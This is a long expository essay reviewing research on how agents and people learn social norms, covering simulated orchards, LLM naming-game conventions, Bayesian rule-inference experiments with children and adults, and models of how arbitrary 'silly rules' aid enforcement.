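Sampling probably made this worse. Fulfilling an obligation can take many steps, and an agent gives up partway if its next draw leaves the obligation out. An agent that is 80% sure of an obligation has only a 51% chance of drawing it three times in a row. At 60%, the chance is 22%. Each abandoned task gives observers less reason to believe in the obligation, so they become less likely to draw it too. Prohibitions are less vulnerable because they don't require an agent to finish anything. An agent that drops a prohibition for ten steps can break it only if it comes across a forbidden apple in that time.

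Both problems were present at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Letting agents finish any obligation they had started would help separate their effects.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also suggest that norms may sometimes be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare alternative strategy can't displace them. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every novice had the same built-in motive to comply. Testing it would require novices without that motive.

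Decades earlier, psychologists had replaced the members of human groups in much the same way. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif had groups of four high school students watch a still point of light in a dark room, which seems to move, and estimate aloud how far it moved. At first, three of the four were collaborators who gave inflated estimates. After every 30 rounds, a new student replaced a collaborator. Once the collaborators were gone, new students replaced the longest-serving members for several more generations.

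Groups without collaborators settled on a median of 4 to 6 inches. The collaborators' estimates centered on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others, and students conformed less to the 18-inch norm. Each condition had only two groups. The students also thought they were taking a test of accuracy, so they may have been treating the other estimates as information about the light instead of following a rule.

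Still, the study suggests that the orchard leaves out differences in how natural rules are, since every candidate norm there has the same prior. In an earlier version of the light experiment by Jacobs and Campbell, each new student's estimates were slightly closer to the natural range than those of the older members, and the imposed norm decayed over the generations.

MacNeil and Sherif also describe a study by Weick and Gilfillan that is closer to the problem with obligations. Without talking, groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target, and the experimenters assigned each group a procedure. Groups given a difficult procedure replaced it with an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups given an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, even though other procedures were just as easy. People evidently prefer procedures that take less effort, whereas the orchard's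 agents lost their obligations because they often failed to carry them out.

### Norms that nobody brought

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed the experienced agents. Three learners, one in each role, started with the usual low priors. They sampled norms as before but followed each draw for 15 steps instead of ten, a change meant to help norms emerge.

An agent's first draw includes each of the 68 candidate norms with 5% probability, so it contains 3.4 norms on average. If one agent draws "do not move while facing east", the others see it avoid such moves and become slightly more confident that the rule exists, which makes them more likely to draw it too. Their compliance then raises the first agent's confidence. This works partly because each agent assumes the others already know the norms, so it mistakes their experiments for knowledge.

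Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan plot both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs, because the arithmetic mean can hide disagreement. If two agents are 99% sure of a norm and a third is 1% sure, the arithmetic mean is 0.66, the same as if all three were 66% sure. The geometric mean (for three agents, the cube root of the product of their beliefs) is 0.21 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. In the experiment, the arithmetic mean rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply as the remaining doubters came to agree.

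The plot includes only the top five norms with a final belief of at least 0.95, so it was guaranteed to show belief rising. It is evidence that agents can converge on a norm, but it doesn't show how often candidate norms fail to spread.

The norms they converged on were often useless. The three most common each emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. Two forbade moving at all when the river was more than 55% or 60% dirty, and the third required egalitarians to clean it once it was more than 30% dirty. The rule against moving while facing east emerged in six runs, more often than the rule against taking apples from another's territory, which emerged in four. (These counts are approximate. The appendix prints the top figure as "0.61%", evidently meaning a fraction, and lists two rules twice with different frequencies.)

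Useless norms can persist because the agents are averse to breaking any norm they believe in and don't consider whether it helps anyone when they learn or plan. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents that are more strategic about compliance to arrive at better norms, but note that even functionless rules may help stabilize a normative system.

People can also settle on a shared practice without a founder. In Mohan and Biro's (2026) *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, both members of a pair saw the same two colors on each trial, drawn from a set of seven. Both scored if they chose the same color without communicating. A pair could solve this by ranking the colors in the same order, and any of the 5,040 possible orders would work. Of 40 pairs, 19 arrived at a shared ranking within 294 trials.

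Surprisingly, among the pairs that succeeded, those who knew from the start that they had to match took 151 trials on average, while those who had to discover this took 70. Mohan and Biro suspect that the informed partners kept adjusting to each other when one of them should have stopped, although participants' accounts of their strategies didn't confirm this. If they're right, it helps to behave consistently long enough for someone else to learn from you, which may also be why longer draws helped in the orchard.

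They then paired 21 people who had formed a ranking with new partners. Thirteen of these pairs formed a ranking, in 121 trials on average, compared with 175 for similar pairs of novices. But the old rankings didn't carry over. The experienced players had returned after an average of 71.5 days, and only two could recall their ranking reliably. This is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone remembers a convention and tries to pass it on.

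### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether large language models form conventions in a similar game. In each population, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a larger population.

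Three of the four models, which date from 2023 and 2024, reached a population-wide convention by round 15, but the least advanced, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. The agents may not have needed anything as complex as rule induction. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents who always used a rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

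Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these results would look the same if the models were drawing on their training data. A model trained on descriptions of such games may have already learned that players are supposed to converge. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a discovery of how conventions begin, but a weaker reason to doubt that the agents coordinated, since those descriptions wouldn't specify which letter their population would settle on.

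More recent work confirms that language models can converge, but the result varies with the model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached a convention did so at least twice as fast as the simple simulated agents of the classic naming game. One model failed to converge in one of its three runs. In one illustrative run, six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention after 162 interactions. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) also concludes that the outcome depends on the model's architecture.

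### Do norms need enforcement?

None of these groups punished anyone for departing from the shared practice. The color and naming games didn't need punishment, because a player who departs from the convention while others follow it loses points. Mohan and Biro reserve the word "convention" for such cases and use "norm" where self-interest may conflict with the good of the group. The orchard's rule against taking other agents' apples is a norm in this narrower sense, so the success of conventions gives little evidence of whether the rule could survive without enforcement.

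Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that norms can emerge without enforcement as long as agents are sufficiently motivated to comply. The researchers motivated their agents by building in a penalty for violations. Without that penalty or some other reason to comply, an agent could be certain of the rule and still take the apple, and the loop would break at its first step. Even one such agent could greatly weaken the others' belief in the rule, since they would count its violations as evidence against it.

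Many people do seem to have some motive of this kind. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave online participants 20 money units, which fell by one each second while they moved a circle across a screen. The instructions stated a rule to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost participants about half their money. They were anonymous and alone, and jumping the light harmed nobody and went unpunished. Even so, 70% waited. Among participants who first answered questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited.

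This is good evidence that punishment isn't necessary for widespread compliance, at least when the stakes are small and someone has stated the rule. But 30% to 42% broke the rule, far more than the few lapses that a normative equilibrium allows. Gächter and colleagues also found that rule-breaking was contagious, though it remained moderate. *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, reports that the average person becomes more inclined to break an arbitrary rule as more of their peers do. An unenforced norm could therefore start to break down even among people who would have followed it if everyone else had.

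Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that they set out to explain how agents learn what the norms are, not why they comply, and that designers can often give machines a motive to comply. Where designers can't control motives, the model can include sanctions. Agents could punish with the "zapping beams" that Melting Pot already provides, learn to retaliate by taking a thief's apples, or follow a further norm that requires them to punish violators. The 68 candidate norms already include one of this kind.

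Because the model represents beliefs and motives separately, researchers could vary how strongly sanctions act as evidence and as a motive, and measure what each effect contributes. For example, they could gradually add agents with no built-in motive to comply and measure how many it takes before the orchard's norms break down, with and without punishment.

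## How people infer a rule from a few examples

The newcomer in the simulated orchard had to infer norms from behavior alone, since nobody there ever called an act a violation. People usually get more help. When a parent says "Don't!" or a colleague winces, the learner knows that something just broke a rule, but she still has to work out which one. Psychologists have given people problems of this kind and compared their answers with those of a Bayesian learner.

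### The size principle

Suppose a family has one of two rules about mess. The narrow rule forbids making a mess, and the broad rule also forbids leaving a mess that somebody else made. If there are four ways to make a mess and four ways to leave one, the narrow rule covers four violations and the broad rule covers eight.

A parent now picks a violation at random, a case of making a mess, and points it out to a child. The chance of picking that particular violation was 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. The example favors the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and if the next two examples also involve making a mess, the ratio grows to 2³, or 8 to 1. A child who first thought the two rules equally likely would give the narrow one a probability of 67% after one example, 80% after two and 89% after three. But one scolding for leaving a mess would eliminate the narrow rule, because it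 doesn't cover that case.

Under the size principle, each new example makes the rule that covers the fewest cases more probable relative to the other rules that fit all the examples. This lets a learner find the limits of a rule without anyone telling her what it doesn't forbid. Children face the same problem when they learn a word like "dog", because nobody lists for them everything that isn't a dog.

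The calculation depends on a sampling assumption, in this case that the parent chose the examples from among violations of the rule. If the child, not knowing the rule, had instead asked about three acts that all happened to involve making a mess, the parent would have said "that's against the rule" each time, whichever rule the family has. The answers then wouldn't favor the narrow rule. Real upbringing probably falls somewhere in between. Parents notice a child who knocks over a vase more readily than one who fails to catch it, so three scoldings for things a child did favor the narrow rule by less than 8 to 1.

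### Doing something or letting it happen

Many moral rules treat causing something bad differently from letting it happen. Some psychologists attribute this distinction to emotional reactions and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that people could learn it through the size principle. An act-based rule forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen. A rule that forbids both covers everything the act-based rule covers and more, like the broad rule about mess.

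Nichols and colleagues showed participants examples of people violating a rule and asked whether other cases violated it too. When the examples involved someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts that caused other outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome, according to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016). *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough.

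One example is weak evidence, since in the family above it would leave a one in three chance that the broad rule was the right one. So participants probably expected the rule to be act-based before they saw any evidence, unless they thought a rule against allowing the outcome would cover far more cases than an act-based one.

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn that expectation, although it might instead be innate. On their account, it is an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and is usually illustrated with bags of marbles. If someone opens ten bags and finds that each holds marbles of only one color, she can infer from a single red marble in the eleventh bag that the rest of that bag is probably red. Similarly, suppose someone has learned 20 rules and 18 were act-based. A simple estimate, which adds one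 imaginary rule of each kind so that she is never completely certain, puts the chance that the next rule is act-based at 19/22, or 86%. One example that favors the act-based version by 2 to 1 then raises it to 93%.

An innate expectation and a learned one would look the same in adults who grew up with mostly act-based rules. To tell them apart, researchers could teach people a series of rules against letting things happen and then give them one ambiguous example of a new rule. If the expectation is a learned overhypothesis, people should become more willing to read the new rule broadly, while a fixed innate bias would leave their answers unchanged.

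It's also unclear how strongly ordinary experience supports the overhypothesis. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) points out that people often wrong each other by omission, such as by not paying debts, not answering emails or forgetting birthdays. The size principle can accommodate rules against such omissions, because one suitable example eliminates the act-based version. But the more of these rules a child learns, the less reason she has to expect the next rule to be act-based.

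When Nichols and colleagues call this learning rational, they mean the learner draws a sensible conclusion about which rule a community has, not that the rule is good. May adds that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents and society treat as a violation, which could be a poor guide to ethics. He also doubts that learning from examples explains every change in people's rules. American attitudes toward gay people changed within a few decades across many age groups and religious denominations. May thinks many people changed their minds without new examples of violations, because they loved a daughter or friend who came out and couldn't reconcile accepting her relationship with condemning others like it.

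### Who the rule applies to

Some rules apply to certain groups of people but not others. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) call these rules parochial and contrast them with inclusive rules. They cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A more everyday example is the rule that only cashiers may take money from the register.

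A common explanation of parochial rules is that people automatically treat a group's habits as binding on its members. In earlier experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that one imaginary group, the Hibbles, ate red berries and another, the Glerks, ate purple ones. Most children between 3 and 12 said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries.

Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could produce parochial rules without such a bias. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, each either a Hibble or a Glerk. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from one group, were singled out with the words "This is against the rule." That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's population, depending on the condition. Because both groups wore ribbons equally often, a tendency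 to turn group habits into norms couldn't explain a difference between conditions.

The size principle does predict a difference. If the rule banned ribbons for everyone, four randomly chosen violators would all come from a 20% minority only once in 625 times (0.2⁴), so that outcome would be suspicious. They would all come from an 80% majority 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

The 480 adults each saw one of the four conditions. The 120 children, aged 5 to 8, saw only the 20% or the 80% condition. The table gives the share of judgments in which participants thought a ribbon wearer from the *other* group was also breaking the rule, next to the prediction of a Bayesian model that assigns equal prior probability to parochial and inclusive rules.

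| Share of the island in the group shown | Bayesian prediction | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The answers of the adults and the 7- and 8-year-olds moved in the predicted direction. In 33% of usable trials in the 20% condition, the 7- and 8-year-olds restricted the rule to the group shown, compared with 18% in the 80% condition. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although the size of the group made some difference when they put the rule into their own words.

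Both adults and children were far more inclusive than the model. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a prior in favor of inclusive rules. Without such a prior, a learner who followed the size principle would never extend a rule beyond the group in the examples.

A prior can't explain the whole gap, though. Whatever prior a learner starts with, moving from the 20% to the 80% condition should multiply her odds in favor of an inclusive rule by (0.8/0.2)⁴, or 256. The adults' odds rose by a factor of about 2.4 and the children's by about 1.1. Even a single example should have produced a factor of 4. Perhaps participants thought the experimenters had picked all four violators together, which would make them little more informative than one example. Or participants may have differed so much in their priors that most would have given the same answer in either condition. The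 study can't distinguish these explanations, because every participant saw four examples. Varying the number of examples would test the size principle's most distinctive prediction, that the preference for the narrow rule grows with each example.

Adults also judged a purple, spiky visitor to the island. In the 20% condition, they thought 42% of the time that the visitor was breaking the rule by wearing a ribbon, compared with 28% for islanders from the other group. This makes sense if they were reasoning about the examples. The video had passed over many ribbon wearers from the other group, which suggested that those islanders could wear ribbons, but it gave no such evidence about visitors.

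Why the youngest children ignored the size of the group is unclear. Children of 3 and 4 can already use this kind of statistical evidence to infer preferences. For example, when someone takes blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, they infer that she likes blue flowers. Partington and colleagues note that children tend to think of preferences as personal but readily generalize norms to other people. If so, the youngest children may have understood the statistics and still assumed that a rule applies to everyone.

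These results count against the view that people automatically confine norms to groups, but group bias may still play a part in real life, where people have loyalties and often choose whom to learn from. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) argue in *Is children's norm learning rational?* that researchers in the older experiments used the wrong standard for bias when they compared children's answers with chance. A learner who has seen only evidence that fits a parochial rule *should* favor such a rule more often than chance. In a meta-analysis of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, the children's judgments were suitably sensitive to the evidence they had received.

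### What the rules leave out

No list of rules covers everything, so someone who has learned a few needs a way to judge acts that none of them mention. They can assume that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty, or that whatever isn't explicitly permitted is forbidden, which is known as residual prohibition. Both are called closure principles because they settle the cases that the stated rules leave open.

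Nichols argues in *Rational rules* (2021) that people learn the principle of natural liberty by statistical inference. The evidence comes from experiments he ran with Jerry Gaus, which Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated and extended in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023). Adults read about a farm with four barns, where an older mouse teaches the others only two rules, both about visiting barns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned.

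The average rating was 1.93 when the rules allowed mice in the red and yellow barns and 5.74 when the rules prohibited mice from visiting those barns, with 40 participants in each condition. The same people would presumably have accepted either closure principle, depending on which kind of rule they had read.

The proposed explanation is that participants make another sampling assumption, namely that the older mouse knows the rules and picks the most informative ones to teach. If only two barns are off limits, the quickest way to explain this is to name them. If mice could go anywhere they liked, a helpful teacher would have no reason to name two permitted barns.

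This explains the ratings well, but it doesn't show how people came to have the closure principles. Adults have years of experience with sentences like "you can play in the living room" and know what they usually imply. The experiments show that adults can draw the right inference from two rules. Establishing that this inference is learned would require showing that children acquire it from evidence.

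Stegall and colleagues tested 103 children aged 4 to 6. Of those who heard that mice could visit two barns, 23 out of 34 thought it wasn't okay to visit another barn, the green one, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Of those who heard about two forbidden barns, 25 out of 35 thought the green one was fine, and older children were more likely to say so. The inference therefore seems to develop during these years, but the study doesn't show whether experience or maturation is responsible.

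Obligations produced a more surprising difference between adults and children. Another 40 adults learned that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to think that Marky could also visit the green one, but they disagreed a lot, and their average rating of 4.02 was not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. Of 33 children, 23 thought he couldn't. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be strict about norms or confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. They also suggest that American adults may value individual choice more than adults elsewhere, in which case adults from communities with stricter norms might answer as the children did.

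Neither children nor adults tended to infer that Marky had to visit the green barn, whichever rules they had learned. People may therefore have to learn many obligations one at a time. Stegall and colleagues doubt that people learn all obligations this way, since young children already think that people are obliged to help strangers.

### A norm from a single action

In all these experiments, someone told participants that a rule existed. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that some three-year-olds infer a rule without being told that one exists.

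Schmidt and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 48 children from German daycare centers. A woman pulled some objects out of a bag, laughed in surprise and did something pointless with them, such as using a piece of wood to push another object along. A puppet that had been asleep then did much the same thing in a different way. The researchers counted the trials, out of four, in which a child objected.

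The woman demonstrated the action to some children. Others happened to see a stranger do it at the next table, either on purpose or by accident ("Oops!"). In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a trash bag and the woman was plainly making up the action on the spot, so the children had even less reason to think there was a proper way to do it.

| Average number of trials with a protest, out of 4 | Demonstrated to the child | Deliberate, seen by chance | Accidental, seen by chance |
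|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the woman's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a trash bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Children objected significantly more after a deliberate action than after an accident. Enjoyment of correcting the puppet can't explain this difference, though every child in the final sample had already corrected it during the warm-up. But children who happened to see a stranger deliberately play with junk objected in only about 20% of trials. That figure includes milder responses than "You should not do it this way!", such as showing the puppet the original action or telling an adult that the puppet did it differently. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to intervene, so more may have seen a norm than objected. They call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", which seems a strong label for a minority response.

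The size principle compares rules on the assumption that one of them is in force, and it needs several examples to favor a narrow rule strongly. That requirement doesn't apply to these children, who had to decide from one action whether there was a rule at all.

A Bayesian learner could decide this much as the orchard newcomer did, by comparing how likely the woman would be to act this way with and without a norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child initially sees a 10% chance that there is a proper way to handle the objects. If there is one, the woman would use it 80% of the time. If there isn't, she could act in many other ways and would act this way only 10% of the time. Seeing her do it raises the child's estimate to 47%. An accident would be equally likely with or without a norm, so it would leave the estimate at 10%.

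This fits the difference between deliberate and accidental actions. It also fits the lower rate of protest in the second experiment, because a sensible child should give a lower prior to a norm about trash. That comparison is tentative, since each condition had only 16 children. The children may have been reasoning well, because in a daycare center there may well be a proper way to do most of the odd things adults do with objects.

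The children held the puppet to a norm that it had never seen anyone follow, much as the younger children in the island experiment assumed that a rule applies to everyone. Any Bayesian account of either result has to give the children a prior that favors norms that apply widely.

### What might be innate

Researchers disagree about how much of people's ability to learn norms is innate. Theories that seem to conflict may concern different parts of a Bayesian learner, so it helps to identify which parts each theory treats as innate: the hypothesis space, the prior, the sampling assumption or the motive to comply.

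Some theorists think that humans evolved mental mechanisms specifically for norms. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose an innate system for acquiring norms and putting them into practice. Maciek Chudek and Joseph Henrich, whom Partington and colleagues quote, argue that natural selection favored people who were good at recognizing common behavior in their community and disposed to adopt it. In Bayesian terms, this would give people a built-in prior that common behavior reflects a norm, along with a motive to comply.

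Evidence about whether the prior is innate may not bear on whether the motive is. It would count against an innate prior if people's tendency to treat common behavior as a norm depended entirely on how often adults had corrected them for departing from it. The inclusive answers on the island count against only one version of an innate prior, in which people expect norms to apply only within a group. It would count against an innate motive if children complied only with the kinds of rules that others had rewarded them for following or punished them for breaking. Most of the people who waited alone at a red light in the experiment described earlier evidently had some motive to follow rules, but they were adults who could have acquired it in many ways.

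John Mikhail's theory of moral grammar is mainly about the hypothesis space. Phelan, reviewing Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, explains that Mikhail models moral thinking on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky argued that children get too little evidence to learn grammar without innate knowledge, and Mikhail makes a similar argument about moral rules. His learner would start with closure principles and a structured set of possible rules that distinguish acts from omissions and intended effects from side effects. If children could learn rules that violate this grammar as easily as rules that fit it, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

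Nichols replies that children get enough evidence to learn these distinctions with general methods of inference. His learner also starts with concepts such as cause, intention and prohibition, which it needs to form candidate rules, and a sampling assumption, which it needs to favor the narrow ones. It differs from Mikhail's mainly in that it learns its priors and closure principles. The finding that would most weaken Nichols's account is a strong preference for act-based rules in children who had learned few of them.

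Even if his account is possible, it may not describe how children learn. Rules about ribbons and barns are much simpler than the moral rules people know. Most adults understand that self-defense can justify violence, that an honest mistake can excuse taking someone's coat, and that carelessness can be wrong even when nobody meant harm. These experiments have not yet shown that a learner could infer such rules from the examples a child encounters.

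Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the idea that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for norms. She focuses on the behavior of complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. In her view, these activities teach each generation the rules and build the mental processes that children use to understand and follow them. A Bayesian learner based on her account would start with general methods of learning and acquire everything specific to norms, including the motive to comply, from other people. It would count against her account if children developed the same expectations about norms at the same age across communities whose adults differed greatly in how much they corrected children and explained norms to them.

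The experiments with three-year-olds don't show whether a readiness to see norms is innate or learned. Some children objected to the puppet, which could reflect an innate readiness or three years of hearing adults say "not like that". The youngest children on the island were the most inclusive, which suggests that this prior appears early, but they too may have learned it at home if most household rules applied to everyone.

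People could also be born with some parts of their norm psychology and learn others. For example, they might be born with a motive to fit in but learn which kinds of rules to expect. Westra and Andrews (2023) sympathize with Heyes's criticism but think an even wider range of processes contributes to norm psychology. Their earlier paper, *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, notes that existing theories appeal to mechanisms as different as reinforcement learning, shared intentions and specialized adaptations.

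May suggests testing Nichols's theory on artificial learners. If they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, this might count against the theory. Success would be informative only if their training resembled a child's experience, and large language models are trained on far more text about morality than any child has heard. A more direct test would be to repeat the trash-bag experiment in communities where adults rarely correct small children. If the three-year-olds there objected to the puppet as often as the German children did, Heyes's theory would be harder to defend.

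## Arbitrary rules and what punishing them teaches

The three-year-olds who corrected the puppet were enforcing a pointless rule about how to handle junk. Adults do much the same when they frown at someone who wears the wrong color to a funeral. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call such norms silly rules and argue that these rules can make a group's useful rules work better.

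In their terms, a rule is important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else. When a driver keeps to the speed limit, other people on the road are less likely to get hurt. A rule is silly if nobody else gains anything material from compliance. A woman who breaks a dress code by leaving her head uncovered may offend people, and they may punish her, but she does them no material harm. "Silly" refers only to these direct effects, and people who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

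Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly colored feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. A visitor who copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would also break the rules.

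It's puzzling that groups put effort into such rules. The rules may be an easy way to signal who belongs to the group. They may also survive because people can't tell which of their inherited customs matter. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Latin American groups who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. People there generally say only that it's their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A group that dropped every custom without an obvious purpose would have lost this protection.

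Another explanation, based on the models in this section, is that each silly rule gives people more chances to watch or practice enforcement, and what they learn carries over to the rules that matter.

### Finding out whether anyone enforces the rules

An important rule protects people only if others enforce it, and a group member may not know how many others would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a group whose members must decide whether to stay despite this uncertainty.

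In each period, the members meet in random pairs. One of each pair becomes the potential victim of a violation and the other a bystander. An outsider, whom the researchers call a scofflaw, then keeps or breaks a rule, depending on whether the bystander is someone who punishes. The model has five main quantities:

- θ is the share of members who are punishers. A punisher punishes every violation she witnesses, and other members never punish. Nobody knows θ.
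- R is what the victim gains if the outsider keeps an important rule, and what she loses if he breaks it. If the rule is silly, she gains or loses nothing.
- c is what a punisher pays in each interaction to signal that she would punish.
- d, the density, is the share of interactions that fall under a silly rule.
- γ is the weight that members give to later rewards relative to earlier ones.

Members know all the rules and payoffs from the start. Before each interaction, they can leave for a payoff of 0 from then on. With R = 1, a victim's expected payoff from an important interaction is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. Ignoring the cost of signaling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

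Silly interactions happen in addition to important ones and give members extra chances to see whether a bystander is a punisher. At a density of 0.9, a member has ten interactions in the time she would otherwise have had one, and on average one of the ten is important. The researchers adjust the discount to 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ) so that important interactions are worth the same in total at any density.

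A member's belief about θ consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has seen. Her estimate of θ is α/(α + β), and each new bystander adds one to α if he punishes or to β if he doesn't. Someone who starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 estimates θ at 60%, but with no more confidence than if she had met two people. If the next bystander doesn't punish, her estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%.

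Suppose that θ really is 60%, so she would do well to stay. After five important interactions in a group without silly rules, she has seen five bystanders. There is a 32% chance that at most two of them were punishers, in which case her estimate falls below half and the group looks like a bad deal. In a group with a density of 0.9, she sees about 50 bystanders in the same time, and the chance that her estimate ends up below half is only 6%. If θ is really 40% and she should leave, her chance of still estimating it above half is 32% after five bystanders and 10% after fifty. (The agents in the model don't wait for a fixed number of observations. They reconsider before every interaction and take into account that staying would teach them more.)

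If signaling is free, a higher density is always better for members. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this using the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member could expect to earn if she knew θ exactly. This value falls to zero as d approaches 1. In the proof, a member takes part in 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides once and for all. With d close enough to 1, she can learn as much as she likes about the group at almost no risk. At a density of 0.99, she sees 10 bystanders and faces 0.1 important interactions on average. At 0.9999, she sees 100 bystanders and faces 0.01.

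Once signaling costs something, silly rules help only in some circumstances. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings, in three scenarios:

| Scenario | True share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of a higher density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, as if from 50 observations | More groups shrink and collapse |
| Shaken confidence | 60% | 60%, as if from 2 observations | More groups survive, with more members |
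| Real decline in enforcement | 40% | 60%, as if from 2 observations | Groups collapse sooner |

Members of the settled group already know θ quite well, so silly rules only reduce their payoffs. When each signal lowered a member's payoff by 0.02, dense groups collapsed quickly. With θ at 60%, a victim gains 0.2 on average from an important interaction, but a punisher at a density of 0.9 loses 0.2 on ten signals in the same time, and she is the victim only half the time.

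When members' confidence was low and signaling was only a small burden, silly rules helped groups more than they hurt them. About 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps (the time in which a member expects 250 important interactions), with an average of about 50 members. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilized.

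In the third scenario, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count a quick collapse as a success, because people in a group that rarely enforces its important rules are better off leaving. Most of the dense groups collapsed within a few timesteps. Each signal cost only 0.0005 in this scenario, so better information is a more likely reason for the collapses than the cost of signals.

The researchers describe this as an effect on *legibility*, a term from robotics for how easily an observer can read someone's intentions from their actions. A normative system is legible in their sense if people can easily tell how well it is working. They raise the possibility that many machines could join a human group and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a highway. People would then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules. The researchers also warn against treating every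 enforced rule as equally important. A machine that couldn't follow all the rules at once should give up the silly ones first, so it would have to know which ones those are.

The model makes silly rules look more informative than they probably are, because its punishers punish violations of every rule. In a real village, someone who mocks a man for his bright feathers might still look away when a neighbor steals meat. The weaker the link between these two kinds of punishment, the less a member can learn about the important rules by watching people enforce silly ones.

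The model also leaves out the cost of compliance. Only the outsiders have to comply, and the model ignores their payoffs, so c covers only the cost of enforcement. The hours Awá men spend making arrows are at least partly a cost of compliance, and that cost seems large. The model therefore explains silly rules like greetings much better than silly rules that take hours to follow.

### Learning to avoid a poisonous berry

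The members of these groups know how to punish from the start. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents have to learn how to punish, and a pointless rule helps them learn.

Eight agents at a time look for berries in a small two-dimensional world. Each has its own neural network, starts out acting at random, and learns by trial and error. It receives only an image of its immediate surroundings and its own rewards. Berries come in 24 colors and are plentiful, so agents don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points.

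Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the value of any berry it eats drops to 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily learn which one caused the drop. Machine learning researchers call this a credit assignment problem. People who eat untreated maize for years face a similar problem.

Agents can also fire a beam at each other. The shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that has eaten a forbidden berry carries a mark that only the other agents can see. A shooter that hits a marked target gains 15 points instead of losing 20, and the mark disappears.

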